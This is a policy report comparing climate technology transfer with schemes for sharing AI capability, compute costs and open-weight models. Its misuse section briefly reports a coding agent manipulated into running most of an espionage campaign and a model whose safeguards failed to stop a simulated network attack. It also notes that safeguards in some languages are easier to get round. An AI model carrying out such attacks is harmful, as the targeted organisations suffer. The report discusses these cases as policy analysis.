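Research and education both seem to affect whether a technology takes root, though in different ways. Aghion and Jaravel cite Griffith and colleagues (2004), who found that research speeds up both innovation and the transfer of technology from elsewhere. Estimates that ignore the effect on transfer greatly understate the value of research to society. Vandenbussche and colleagues (2006) found that university education is associated with faster productivity growth mainly in countries near the technological frontier.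 A study of American states found the same for research universities, while two-year colleges did more for states that were further behind. If this pattern holds for poorer countries, a school for inverter technicians may be a better first investment than a research laboratory.

That condition is very uncertain, because the two international studies used data from rich countries, and even an American state behind California is rich by world standards. The studies also measured overall productivity, which depends on many things besides absorptive capacity.

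Dechezleprêtre, Glachant and Ménière studied climate technology patents filed in 66 countries. A country's existing skills in a given technology predicted how much patented foreign technology it received, while its general level of education mattered less. This fits the Chinese solar case, where a few hundred people with the right experience probably mattered more than the average length of schooling. Developers of carbon credit projects claimed technology transfer more often in countries with fewer technical skills, but probably because those countries had to import their equipment.

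UNFCCC's third review of the CTCN found that training and planning support produced different gains in different countries because their institutions, resources and technical expertise differed. Some countries were also better able to take advantage of new funding. The review did not measure national capacity or compare countries systematically, so this finding is a judgement based on interviews and documents.

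It is still plausible, because a country needs some capacity even to ask for help. Most of the national contact offices lack money, and an office that cannot tell which technology would help will send a weak request or none. Cohen and Levinthal described the same problem in firms and called it lockout.

The reviewers recommended that the CTCN identify gaps in each country's capacity early, adjust its help to them and follow up, even if it could then afford fewer projects. The inverter example supports this, since giving the beginner 15 more units of outside knowledge, such as reports, would add 1.5 units to its total, while helping it build 15 more units of its own would add 65. The numbers are invented, and building expertise costs more than sending reports, but in this example it would have to cost over 40 times as much before reports became the better choice.

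### Was it really market size and industrial policy?

A sceptic could say that China succeeded because of its size and heavy government spending, and that any large country with the same policies would have done as well. Good evidence supports part of this argument. According to PV Tech's *‘Diversification is a must’*, China had invested ten times more than Europe in new solar manufacturing since 2011. CSIS describes local governments offering land, tax breaks and finance to solar companies after 2020.

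Costs also mattered, and know-how accounts for more of the lead in some industries than in others. The IEA's *Strengthening supply chains can improve resilience and reduce economic security risks* attributes 65 per cent of the production cost gap in solar wafers and purified silicon, and 75 per cent of the gap in wind blades, to energy and labour. For batteries, more efficient and automated manufacturing explains over 40 per cent of China's advantage over Europe.

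Europe's decline in solar manufacturing is the best argument against the view that absorptive capacity explains where the technology took root. European companies had long experience of making silicon, cells and modules, and so presumably had plenty of absorptive capacity, but they still lost most of the market.

China had almost no domestic demand for solar panels in 2008, when it became the largest producer, so the size of its home market does little to explain how the industry began. Germany and Spain had large markets and bought Chinese panels. Chinese firms needed access to foreign markets. According to the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *China's solar industry at an inflection point*, the industry benefited from the free movement of talent, capital and technology across borders. A newcomer today would face more tariffs and much stronger competitors.

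Money and cheap inputs alone also don't easily explain the order in which Chinese firms entered the four stages. De la Tour and colleagues give the following figures for 2007. The investment figures are for a plant that makes 1,000 tonnes of silicon or, in the later stages, handles 100 megawatts.

| Stage | Investment (USD million) | Share of the supply chain's profit | Technological barrier | China's share of world output |
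|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 140 | 41% | High | 2.5% |
| Ingots and wafers | 95 | 41% | Medium to high | Under 5% |
| Cells | 125 | 11% | Medium to low | 27% |
| Modules | 25 | 7% | Low | 27% |

Chinese firms started where the technology was easiest and moved on to the harder stages later, as the theory of absorptive capacity predicts. Costs and profits alone should have led them into silicon and wafers early. A wafer plant cost less than a cell plant, and the industry's wafer makers earned almost four times as much profit as its cell makers. Purifying silicon uses a great deal of energy, which was relatively cheap in China. A few established companies dominated the early stages of production, so they may also have made entry difficult in other ways.

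India does not fit either explanation well. It has the third-largest installed solar capacity of any country, at 180 gigawatts, a large engineering workforce and a government that has tried for years to promote local manufacturing. Yet it made only 4 per cent of the world's modules in 2024. The IEA projects that its share will reach 10 per cent by 2030, so India may just have started late, when a competitor was already selling modules very cheaply.

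Absorptive capacity therefore seems to best explain which firms could enter an industry and where they began, while investment, costs and scale explain which of them came to dominate. Industrial policy can also create absorptive capacity, as when Chinese public institutes did the research on silicon. A government that copies the subsidies but lacks such institutes or experienced engineers to hire should expect a poorer result.

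### Does the concept blame the recipients?

Someone from a poorer country might reasonably object that "low absorptive capacity" is a polite way of blaming the country for the failure. Donors can also use the term as an excuse to do little. Many poorer countries already distrust the phrase "enabling environment" for the same reason.

The theory gives little reason to blame firms or countries that fall behind, since a series of reasonable decisions can lead them there. Private companies have too little incentive to fix this because much of the benefit of a better-trained workforce goes to others. Aghion and Jaravel conclude that governments have to intervene.

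Weak absorptive capacity also has causes abroad. De Coninck and Puig point out that the least developed countries lose qualified people to jobs overseas, a problem that is rare in rich countries. In the American study, the movement of skilled workers to more advanced states accounted for nearly 40 per cent of the measured effect of education. A poor country can pay to train an engineer who then works for a company in Germany or Canada. China recovered some of its own loss when graduates came home to start solar firms, but they returned to a country with capital, suppliers and low costs.

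Providers can also make knowledge easier or harder to absorb. The fraction in the formula depends on how well the knowledge fits the recipient's needs and how much of it is written down. The provider is at fault when local engineers learn less because the CTCN's experts worked remotely on a job that needed fieldwork, or because a supplier withheld the repair manual and software passwords.

The objection is right about one common use of the term. If a donor decides after a project has failed that the country must have lacked absorptive capacity, no evidence could prove the donor wrong. To avoid this, the donor has to assess capacity before the project starts, for example by counting the technicians who can already repair a similar machine or the local firms that could supply parts. It can then budget for filling the gaps.

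## Where AI resembles climate technology and where it does not

UNCTAD's proposed AI hub would borrow from the CTCN, and researchers have also proposed AI funds and shared pools of computing power that have climate counterparts. Some climate findings apply to these schemes almost unchanged, because they concern how organisations behave. For example, an agency that counts workshops but doesn't check on its projects two years later will learn little about whether they improved anyone's AI skills. Other findings depend on features of the equipment, and apply to AI only if it shares those features. Pakistanis could put solar panels on their roofs without money from any fund partly because the panels were cheap, needed no fuel and kept working without the seller's help.

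### Five levels of capability in AI

Suppose the energy ministry of the imaginary solar country wants an AI assistant that answers technicians' questions about broken inverters in the local language.

The quickest way is a *hosted* model, which runs on its owner's computers and answers over the internet. This puts the country at the first level, *use*, and the technicians need only phones and a connection. To *operate and repair* the assistant, the ministry's staff have to run it themselves, which they can do with an *open-weight* model. Anyone can download such a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training that determine its answers. The staff reach the second level if they can tell when the answers have got worse and fix the problem without the developer.

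A country usually *adapts* a model by *fine-tuning* it, which means briefly training it further on new examples such as local repair records. It *produces* a model by training one from scratch, and it *invents* by developing training methods or chips that people elsewhere want. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates the cost of most of these steps.

| Level | In AI | Rough cost |
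|---|---|---|
| Use | Reach a hosted model over the internet | A charge for each use |
| Operate and repair | Run open-weight models for government and critical services on computers under national control | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars, plus tens of millions a year for testing and skilled staff |
| Adapt | Fine-tune a model to local languages and data | Single-digit millions per model |
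| Produce | Train a model from scratch | Single-digit millions to match a model that cost tens of millions in 2023; USD 1–3 billion for one of the leading models of late 2027 |
| Invent | Develop new methods or chips | No comparable estimate |

The costs do not rise steadily with the levels. Fine-tuning a model costs less than building national infrastructure to run one, so a country can adapt models on rented foreign machines before it can operate its own. A country can also run a single assistant without national infrastructure. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) describes experiments in which AI public services ran effectively on modest on-site computers with modest budgets.

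As with solar panels, the level reached depends on the technology in question. A South Korean consortium led by SK Telecom trained a model with 519 billion parameters on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips in about 73 days. That puts the consortium at *produce* for models but at *use* for chips. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, by the Washington think tank CNAS, counts 21 government-backed projects that train models from scratch as of June 2026. About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model.

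A smaller model can still be good enough. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, a model Switzerland trained from scratch, and the fine-tuned version translated confidential documents better than Meta's Llama Scout did. Joshi (2026) concludes in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, from the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates, that complete independence is unrealistic for most countries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that fast adoption can matter more than independence for countries behind the leaders. Most countries could sensibly aim for the second or third level, which is all the ministry's assistant needs.

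### Copies, chips and running costs

A model costs almost nothing to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts trained models, data and algorithms, which many people can use at once, with chips, which are physical objects that a seller can withhold. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. But to answer questions at a normal speed, a computer has to keep the parameters in its chips' fast memory. The Nvidia chips in the Korean project hold about 140 gigabytes each, so Kimi K3 would need at least 20 of them to serve even one user.

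A scheme for sharing AI could give the same model to every country at once, which no climate fund could do with turbines. It would still have to ration *compute*, the specialised chips and chip time needed to train and run models.

Sunlight is free, but AI costs money each time someone uses it. Owners of hosted models bill by the token, a fragment of text, which makes possible the per-token tax proposed in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026). If the ministry's assistant answers two million questions a month at one cent each, it costs USD 240,000 a year, and the bill grows if technicians find it useful and ask more. A climate fund can pay once for a solar plant that keeps supplying cheap electricity, but when a one-year grant for AI ends, the country has to pay for any further use.

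Running a model locally replaces this bill with bills for electricity, cooling and staff. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) identifies compute as the part of a national AI programme with the largest physical footprint. One French installation with 112 AI processors draws about 37 kilowatts, less than half a per cent of the hypothetical solar plant's average output of 10 megawatts. A cluster of 100,000 chips, the size leading developers use, needs 130 to 180 megawatts. Thirteen to eighteen such plants would produce that much energy over a year, but the cluster would still need power from another source at night.

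### Ageing and withdrawal

A wind turbine or solar panel works for decades, but AI chips lose much of their value within a few years as faster ones appear, and a model can fall behind newer ones in months. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, better algorithms halve the compute needed to reach a given performance roughly every eight months.

Delay therefore does more damage in AI than in solar power. At its 2025 pace, the CTCN would have needed more than four years to clear its unfinished requests. In four years, the compute needed for the same performance would halve six times, falling to a sixty-fourth. A feasibility study delayed that long might recommend far too much hardware and a model no longer in use. The same trend helps a country that can wait, because last year's abilities keep getting cheaper. Skills such as collecting good local data and testing whether answers are right should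 also outlast the models.

Hosted access can also end suddenly, like electricity imported through a single cable. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to deny foreigners access to its two most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models for everyone, as Graylin and Rosenwasser recount in *Lawfare*. It restored the more widely used one on 1 July. By contrast, no solar plant stopped working when the United States left the Green Climate Fund.

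An open-weight model resembles an installed solar panel, because a country can keep running the copy it has. CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, argues that the June order made Chinese open models more attractive to European and Asian customers for this reason. But the copy becomes outdated, and the developer may not publish the next version. Chavez (2026), in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, found that Meta's Llama accounted for 14 of the 36 cases in which government projects disclosed a base model. Meta has since judged its newer Muse Spark unsuitable for open release, and Alibaba has signalled a similar change. Governments may partly make up for this, because most of those that build models publish the weights.

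### Misuse and concentrated supply

A donated solar panel is hard to misuse, but advanced AI can be used in cyberattacks. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had manipulated its coding agent into carrying out most of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. In July 2026 British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, running without their safeguards, did so in six or seven.

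Open weights make this harder to manage because developers cannot recall downloaded copies, which protects attackers as well as legitimate recipients. Anyone who has a copy can also train the safeguards out. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, expected this problem to limit how widely an international body could distribute the best systems. The problem is a much weaker reason to withhold a translation model or the ministry's inverter assistant.

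AI also has few suppliers. The United States and China hold about 90 per cent of the computing power for the most advanced models, and Nvidia supplies chips to 45 per cent of the government infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

China dominates solar manufacturing too, but there is a glut of panels, so sellers compete for customers, whereas CNAS describes chip production in 2026 as a binding constraint on building AI computing capacity. A government that builds its own data centre to avoid relying on American cloud companies will probably fill it with American chips, which, as CNAS puts it, only moves the dependence to another layer.

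### Why a country might share AI

The imaginary solar plant avoids 70,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which slows warming in Germany as much as in the country where it is built. A rich country that pays for the plant therefore benefits too, whatever the recipient thinks of it. This gives every donor a reason to want the project to succeed. The incentive is limited, because each donor receives only a small part of the benefit and would receive it even if others paid. It did not stop the United States and the United Kingdom from cutting their contributions.

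Rich countries do not automatically gain when a poorer country uses AI, as they do when it uses climate technology. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) lists reasons they might still share it. One is that companies want to win customers in growing economies before their rivals do. Another is influence, since a government that supplies AI can ask for diplomatic support or for help in keeping chips from a competitor. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States.

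Safety is the closest parallel to the climate motive. Cyberattacks and engineered diseases cross borders, so a country can gain when others use AI carefully. It can also gain by sharing defensive tools, much as the United States shares satellite-tracking data even with China to prevent collisions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals to offer AI resources as a reward for joining a safety agreement. Under one proposal, certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, which closely resembles the Montreal Protocol's mix of money and trade limits. Belfield likewise proposes selling the most advanced chips only to countries whose AI regulation has passed international checks. Customs officers can recognise chips, as they could cylinders of CFCs, but they cannot stop people from downloading AI models.

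The remaining argument for sharing AI is fairness. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They base this claim on human rights, the duty to help others, the luck of birthplace, the shared history of knowledge and the injustice of the world economy. They concede that AI is not yet necessary for most basic rights, and that the human rights argument weakens once people's basic needs are met. Climate negotiators have a more specific case, because rich countries caused most of the harm and agreed to Article 4.5. The nearest legal basis for sharing AI, the right to enjoy the benefits of science in a 1966 human rights covenant, is much vaguer than Article 4.5.

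The main objections to sharing advanced AI concern security and rivalry. Wider access could put dangerous abilities in more hands, and leaders in both the United States and China treat AI leadership as a national priority. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, see this rivalry as a major influence on how AI's benefits spread. Dennis and colleagues also cite models of competition in which sharing technology narrows the gap and tempts a country that was behind to join a race. Climate donors worried about commercial rivals, but hardly anyone argued that another country's wind farms threatened their security.

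Sharing may also be unnecessary for the simplest uses. By January 2025 people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

These motives favour giving recipients different levels of capability. A government that wants lower emissions gains when a recipient learns to build its own solar plants, because more plants are likely to follow. A company that wants customers gains most if recipients keep using its hosted model. CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) makes a related point about Washington's offer to help countries build "sovereign AI", in which chips, leading models and cloud services remain under American control even when the buildings are abroad. CNAS argues that the United States should build its partners' capability, since no country will accept total dependence. That advice may be sound, but climate donors had a better reason to teach recipients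 and still mostly paid for equipment.

### The three explanations applied to AI

The finding that patents are rarely the main obstacle applies even more strongly to AI than to climate technology, because AI companies protect their methods mainly by keeping them secret. Fudan University's summary of the 2026 AI Index, an annual survey from Stanford University, reports that developers disclose less about their training data and model sizes, and that their average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40. A patent exemption would not make them disclose this information. Even open weights do not reveal the data and failed experiments behind them. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that money alone can buy the know-how of the leading laboratories.

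For AI, contract terms may matter more than patents. Dennis and colleagues warn that a provider could forbid recipients to develop competing models or require them to use its cloud service. The lesson from the patent record that does apply to AI is that alternatives matter. Honeywell's position in car coolants depended on the lack of a close substitute, and a model owner's power depends on how good the open models are.

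Absorptive capacity, the ability to take in and use outside knowledge, matters less for basic use of AI than for basic use of climate technology, but it matters more at higher levels of capability. People can question a chatbot in ordinary language, and users with little coding skill can now create software with AI, so some outside knowledge has become much easier to use. Poor infrastructure is a larger barrier to basic use than lack of skill, since only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

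Running, testing and adapting AI models takes skill. Because AI is complex and changes quickly, a country that stops learning risks what Cohen and Levinthal called lockout, where it falls too far behind to make use of new knowledge. Ho and colleagues include education, infrastructure and support for local businesses among the tasks of an international AI body. Countries can also find it hard to keep the people they train. Only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there in 2022.

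Donor control is a more serious problem with hosted models. A climate donor can cancel the next project, but a model's owner, or its government, can also withdraw a model already in use. The June 2026 order came from outside the company, so equal votes on a fund's board would not have helped anyone. Woodward and Rogoyski note that American companies earn a growing share of their income abroad and have good reason to keep serving customers there, but the order overrode that interest.

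Open weights weaken this explanation, since a donor cannot take them back. Donated chips fall in between, because the recipient keeps them but must replace them after a few years, perhaps just as the donor's four-year funding period ends. A country that runs its own models needs steady money for staff and replacement chips.

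## Compute access schemes

Some governments already pay for chip time so that local researchers and firms can train and run AI models, and UN bodies have proposed similar help for poorer countries. These compute access schemes offer free, subsidised or shared hours. They differ in who pays, who owns the chips, who chooses the users and what support users get. These details determine who can cut a user off and whether a beginner can do anything useful with the time.

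| Scheme | Who pays | Who owns the chips | Who chooses the users | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission (running) | Indian government and users | Private Indian companies | Government | Companies run the hardware |
| Brazil's national supercomputing laboratory (running) | Federal government | Federal government | Public research bodies, mainly for academics | Technical help from suppliers |
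| South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing (running) | Government | The state | The centre, including for neighbouring countries | Public staff run the hardware |
| UNCTAD's hub (proposed) | Undecided | No chips | Undecided | Advice and training |
| UNCTAD's shared facility (proposed) | Undecided | Institutions in several countries | Undecided | Joint research |
| American export packages (on offer) | The buyer, perhaps with American loans | American companies keep control | The buyer, within American export rules | Chips, models and cloud services together |
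| China's pledges (for 2026–2031) | China | No chips pledged | Undecided | Courses, joint centres, a weather-warning system |

Only the three national schemes in the table give users subsidised hours today.

### India, Brazil and South Africa

*South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how the IndiaAI Mission's pool of about 18,000 chips works. Private Indian companies compete for contracts to supply and run the chips, and keep ownership of them. The government pays part of the cost, sets the price and decides who gets access. Startups, researchers and universities get discounts of up to 40 per cent, and startups that build foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build applications, pay nothing. In return, firms that benefit must offer the government a stake of roughly 2 to 4 per cent.

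For some firms, that stake could be worth more than the subsidy. Suppose a startup needs 100,000 chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour) and the market price is USD 2.50 each. With the full discount it pays USD 150,000 instead of USD 250,000, saving USD 100,000. If the company is worth USD 5 million, a 3 per cent stake is worth USD 150,000, and it would do better to rent chips elsewhere at the market price. The scheme is a much better deal for a startup that gets its hours free or that has no cash to pay the full price.

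If all 18,000 chips ran all year, they would supply about 158 million hours. Judging the scheme requires knowing more than this capacity: how many hours the government allocated, how many the users consumed and what they built. For example, a startup might win 100,000 hours, discover that its data are unusable and run only 10,000 of them while other applicants wait.

Smaller countries could not easily copy the Indian scheme, which Sharma and Munga attribute partly to India's large budget, its many engineers and its bargaining power with suppliers. They think other countries could still do as India does and use public money to buy the right to decide who uses privately owned machines. A group of African countries could do this together.

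In Brazil the federal government owns the machines. The main one, Santos Dumont, belongs to the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing, and the American company Nvidia and the European company Eviden supply chips and technical help. The laboratory worked with the oil company Petrobras on an AI system that predicts when the moorings of offshore platforms will fail, according to UNCTAD's *Science, Technology and Innovation in the age of AI* (2025), which took the example from the Brazilian government. The project shows skill in adapting AI to a local problem. But Petrobras is a large company that could have paid for such a system itself, so the example does not show that public computing was necessary.

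South Africa's centre is more relevant to a small country because it also serves researchers elsewhere in southern Africa. Ten countries that each need a few dozen chips for a few weeks a year can share one machine instead of each having its own that is mostly idle. But South Africa pays for the centre, so if its budget shrinks or the machine fills up, its government will come under pressure to put its own universities first, and the neighbours have no contract to rely on.

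Earlier cooperation between poorer countries had similar problems. In the 2000s and 2010s, India's Pan-African e-Network connected Indian universities and hospitals with African ones for teaching and medical advice. Sharma and Munga found that delays and unclear responsibilities slowed it, and judge that it transferred a moderate amount of technology. Brazil taught its tropical farming methods in several African countries, where some of the methods damaged soils and used too much water. Farmers and researchers in Mozambique and Zambia then developed versions that needed less water. The improvement came from people who already knew the local conditions, which is a good reason for a compute scheme to put local teams in charge of the work.

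### UNCTAD's two proposals

UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) proposes two institutions. One is a computing facility modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where researchers from many countries would share machines that none of them could afford alone. The other is the hub modelled on the CTCN, which would provide technical assistance, training and a network of experts to help countries adopt, adapt and develop AI. UNCTAD outlines both in a few paragraphs, without a budget or a host, and both remain proposals.

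The comparison with CERN is useful but imperfect. Physicists share a collider because nobody sells time on one, whereas anyone with a credit card can rent AI chips by the hour. A shared facility would therefore have to offer something the market does not, such as a lower price, expert help, or a guarantee that no single government can cut off a user. It would probably still buy chips from the same suppliers as everyone else, since Nvidia held 90 per cent of the market in late 2024, according to UNCTAD. UNCTAD suggests that developing countries buy together to get better terms, which seems sensible even without a shared facility.

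UNCTAD also points out that a computing facility, unlike a collider, can be spread over several countries. That would make it easier to agree on, because more governments could host a part of it. It would also make the facility less suited to training large models, because the chips that train one model have to exchange data constantly and work best side by side. Scattered sites suit many small jobs, which are what most poorer countries need.

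The hub would not provide computing time. If the energy ministry of the imaginary solar country asked for help with its inverter-repair assistant, it would get a plan and perhaps a course, but would have to apply elsewhere for computing. UNCTAD's two proposals therefore separate advice from equipment, as the climate convention did when it made the CTCN responsible for advice and the funds responsible for finance.

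A new AI hub would also overlap with the CTCN. In *Bridging the divide*, an SDG Action article, the CTCN reports that it has supported a feasibility study on AI in Tunisian farming and a database that uses machine learning to assess Panama's coasts, and that it has trained its national contacts in AI. An AI hub could cover health, education and languages, which the CTCN does not. But a ministry that wants AI for its power grid would have two similar offices to approach, and each could refer it to the other.

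### Who would pay

The UN's plans for financing AI capacity in poorer countries rely on voluntary funding. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) lists a report on "innovative voluntary financing options" that the Secretary-General submitted to the General Assembly. The unsteady income of the Climate Technology Centre and Network (CTCN) shows the risk of relying on such funding.

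Such promises can guarantee little. For example, at COP31, the November 2026 climate conference, governments, companies and cities could sign the *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*. The signatories recognise that poorer countries have trouble getting computing capacity, finance and skills, and they call access to these essential. But they also affirm that the pledge's aims are voluntary and "create no new obligations", so a ministry cannot rely on the pledge when planning its budget.

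The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in February 2026, and in October a UNDP delegation visited the bank to move it "from launch to delivery" (UNDP 2026). According to Whitehead (2026), it will start with five countries and aims to mobilise at least USD 1 billion. It is too early for results. Development banks use "mobilise" for money that they persuade others to invest. Investors want a return, so a data centre that charges fees will attract them more than a school for AI technicians.

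### American packages and Chinese training

In July 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to promote exports of complete AI packages, which combine chips, data systems, models, security and applications, and to support them with federal loans and guarantees. Under this sales programme, a country can quickly get a large amount of computing power from the leading suppliers through one contract, possibly with a cheap loan. For a government that can pay, this may be the fastest route to the level of *use*.

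The drawback is that the United States would keep the control that CNAS described. A country that bought a power station on those terms would own the building, but the seller could still turn off the turbine. Most poorer countries also could not afford such a package, and those that borrowed could still be repaying the loan after the chips were no longer useful.

China's alternative is more political. Twenty-nine countries, including Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* also lists Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela. Eight more countries, including Viet Nam, Tanzania, Togo and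 Iran, signed at the end of July, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports the Chinese government's statement that preparations for full operation are continuing. WAICO has a headquarters in Shanghai but no record yet of helping anyone.

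President Xi Jinping made the concrete promises the day after the signing. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, open AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and give 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony*, 2026). None of these pledges concerns chips or computing time, although the centres could later provide some.

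Five thousand places over five years is 1,000 a year for the whole developing world. Three times as many people attended the CTCN's training in 2025 alone, despite its small budget. The Chinese courses may be longer and better, but the number of places is small for a country with China's resources. The weather system could save many lives, but the countries that receive it will be at the level of *use* unless China also teaches their forecasters to run and correct it.

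Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, sees WAICO as a way to move poorer countries onto Chinese AI technology. In July she wrote in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford University, that countries that cannot afford the best American models may find the offer attractive. But she noted that China's earlier attempts to set up such bodies have had limited success, and she wanted to see a broader range of members before she was convinced. Nine members have joined since then, but they do not broaden the range much.

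Recipients can gain from the rivalry between the United States and China if they keep both as possible suppliers. A government that can credibly turn to China will get better terms from American sellers, and the reverse is also true. That advantage shrinks once the government has written all its software for one side's chips.

### What USD 250,000 buys

The CTCN can spend at most USD 250,000 on a pilot project, a sum it calls very small for what countries need. An AI hub modelled on the CTCN might have the same limit. If a chip costs USD 2.50 an hour to rent, USD 250,000 would pay for 100,000 hours, or about 11 chips running continuously for a year.

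The price of USD 2.50 is only an illustration. Rents vary with chip type and contract length, and chips were scarce in 2026, so the next table repeats the calculation at several prices. Its last column compares the hours with the SK Telecom consortium's training run in South Korea, which took up to 2.7 million chip-hours (1,536 chips for about 73 days).

| Price per chip-hour (USD) | Hours for USD 250,000 | Chips running all year | Share of the Korean training run |
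|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 167,000 | 19 | 6% |
| 2.50 | 100,000 | 11 | 4% |
| 5.00 | 50,000 | 6 | 2% |
| 10.00 | 25,000 | 3 | 1% |

A pilot could not pay for a model like the Korean one at any of these prices. At USD 2.50 an hour, the training run would cost about USD 6.7 million, as much as 27 pilots, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. If algorithms keep improving at their recent pace, in a little over three years 100,000 hours would be enough to train it, but by then the model would be far behind the newest ones. Eleven chips are also too few to run Kimi K3, which needs at least 20.

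The same money would cover much more of the work on the ministry's inverter assistant. The staff could start with an open-weight model that fits on one chip and fine-tune it on local repair records. An attempt that takes eight chips for three days uses 576 chip-hours and costs USD 1,440, so twenty attempts cost USD 28,800. If four chips are enough to handle all the technicians' questions, running them for two years costs USD 175,200. That leaves USD 46,000 of the pilot budget, which would pay one engineer on USD 40,000 a year for about 14 months.

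The project in this example would therefore run short of staff before it ran short of chip time. At USD 5 an hour, chips would also become a problem, because the money would cover the same twenty attempts, one year of running the model and less than half a year of the engineer's time. Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate for adapting a model to local languages and data is far above the cost of the chip time in this example. The difference is presumably mostly the cost of data collection, skilled staff and testing.

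The UN's scientific panel on AI comes to a similar view. It thinks language models can be built at modest cost with open models, rented chips and carefully chosen local data, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). It judges that data are the most reusable part of the system but attract the least investment. The panel also recommends tests written by native speakers, because models that work well in English can do much worse in other languages, where their safeguards can also be easier to get round, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. A hub that pays only for chip time would leave out both the data and the tests.

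Sharma and Munga describe LatAm-GPT, for which more than thirty Latin American institutions, coordinated by Chile's national AI centre, have assembled over 8 terabytes of regional text and other material. Each institution still owns its data and licenses them for defined uses. It is unclear how well the model will perform, but the data will remain useful when a better model replaces it.

A CTCN-sized hub could supply little computing overall. If it spent USD 10 million a year, all of it on chips at USD 2.50 an hour, it could keep about 460 running. That is three for each of the 154 developing countries in the climate convention. India's pool is about forty times the hub's total. A hub this size could pay for many small projects like the ministry's assistant, but it should not try to be anyone's main source of computing.

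### Five changes the climate record suggests

The CTCN often gave countries plans that no fund then financed. For AI projects, the money needed after the initial support is mostly for running the system, and a hub should set it aside from the beginning. With USD 1 million, a hub could give ten teams USD 30,000 each to build a first version, then share the other USD 700,000 among the best three to run theirs for three years. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report, likewise recommends a public-interest strategy for access to computing that covers running models as well as developing them.

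Seven of the ten teams would get very little, and the three winners might face the same bill in the fourth year. The first drawback is acceptable because some projects would last. The second is more serious. The hub could reduce its share of the running costs each year, for example from all of them to two-thirds and then one-third, so that the ministry has to fit the assistant into its own budget while it still has help. If the ministry will not pay even a third, it probably does not value the assistant very much.

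Restricted and unsteady contributions made it hard for the CTCN to plan. Cloud companies can create a similar problem for a compute hub by donating computing hours instead of money, because a team cannot spend those hours on data or an engineer, or move them to a cheaper provider. The hub should ask for cash and buy hours by tender, as India does, and it should start a project only when it holds all the money for it.

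A company with idle chips will give away computing hours much more readily than cash, so a hub that refused donated hours might serve fewer people. It could accept them as an extra for projects that would go ahead without them. Keeping the full cost of every project in the bank also has a drawback, because a large balance makes donors think the hub does not need more money. Contributions set by formula, as in the Multilateral Fund, would solve much of this, but rich countries accepted that formula under a treaty with binding duties. AI has no such treaty, and the two richest AI powers are promoting rival schemes.

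**Users could apply directly.** Every CTCN request must go through a government office, and many of those offices have neither money nor staff. An AI hub could take applications straight from universities, hospitals and small firms, tell the national office, and go ahead unless it objected within, say, 30 days. In countries with very little capacity, a regional centre like South Africa's could help applicants write proposals.

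Governments will reasonably object to this, because the office exists so that the country can choose its own priorities. Open applications will also favour well-connected universities in capital cities that already know how to write proposals, though the hub could limit this by reserving some of its hours for first-time applicants. Security is a harder problem. Advanced chips can also help with cyberattacks, so somebody has to check that applicants are what they claim to be, and a foreign hub will know less about a small local firm than the government does. It would make sense to require the government's explicit approval for large allocations, while small ones could go through under the 30-day rule.

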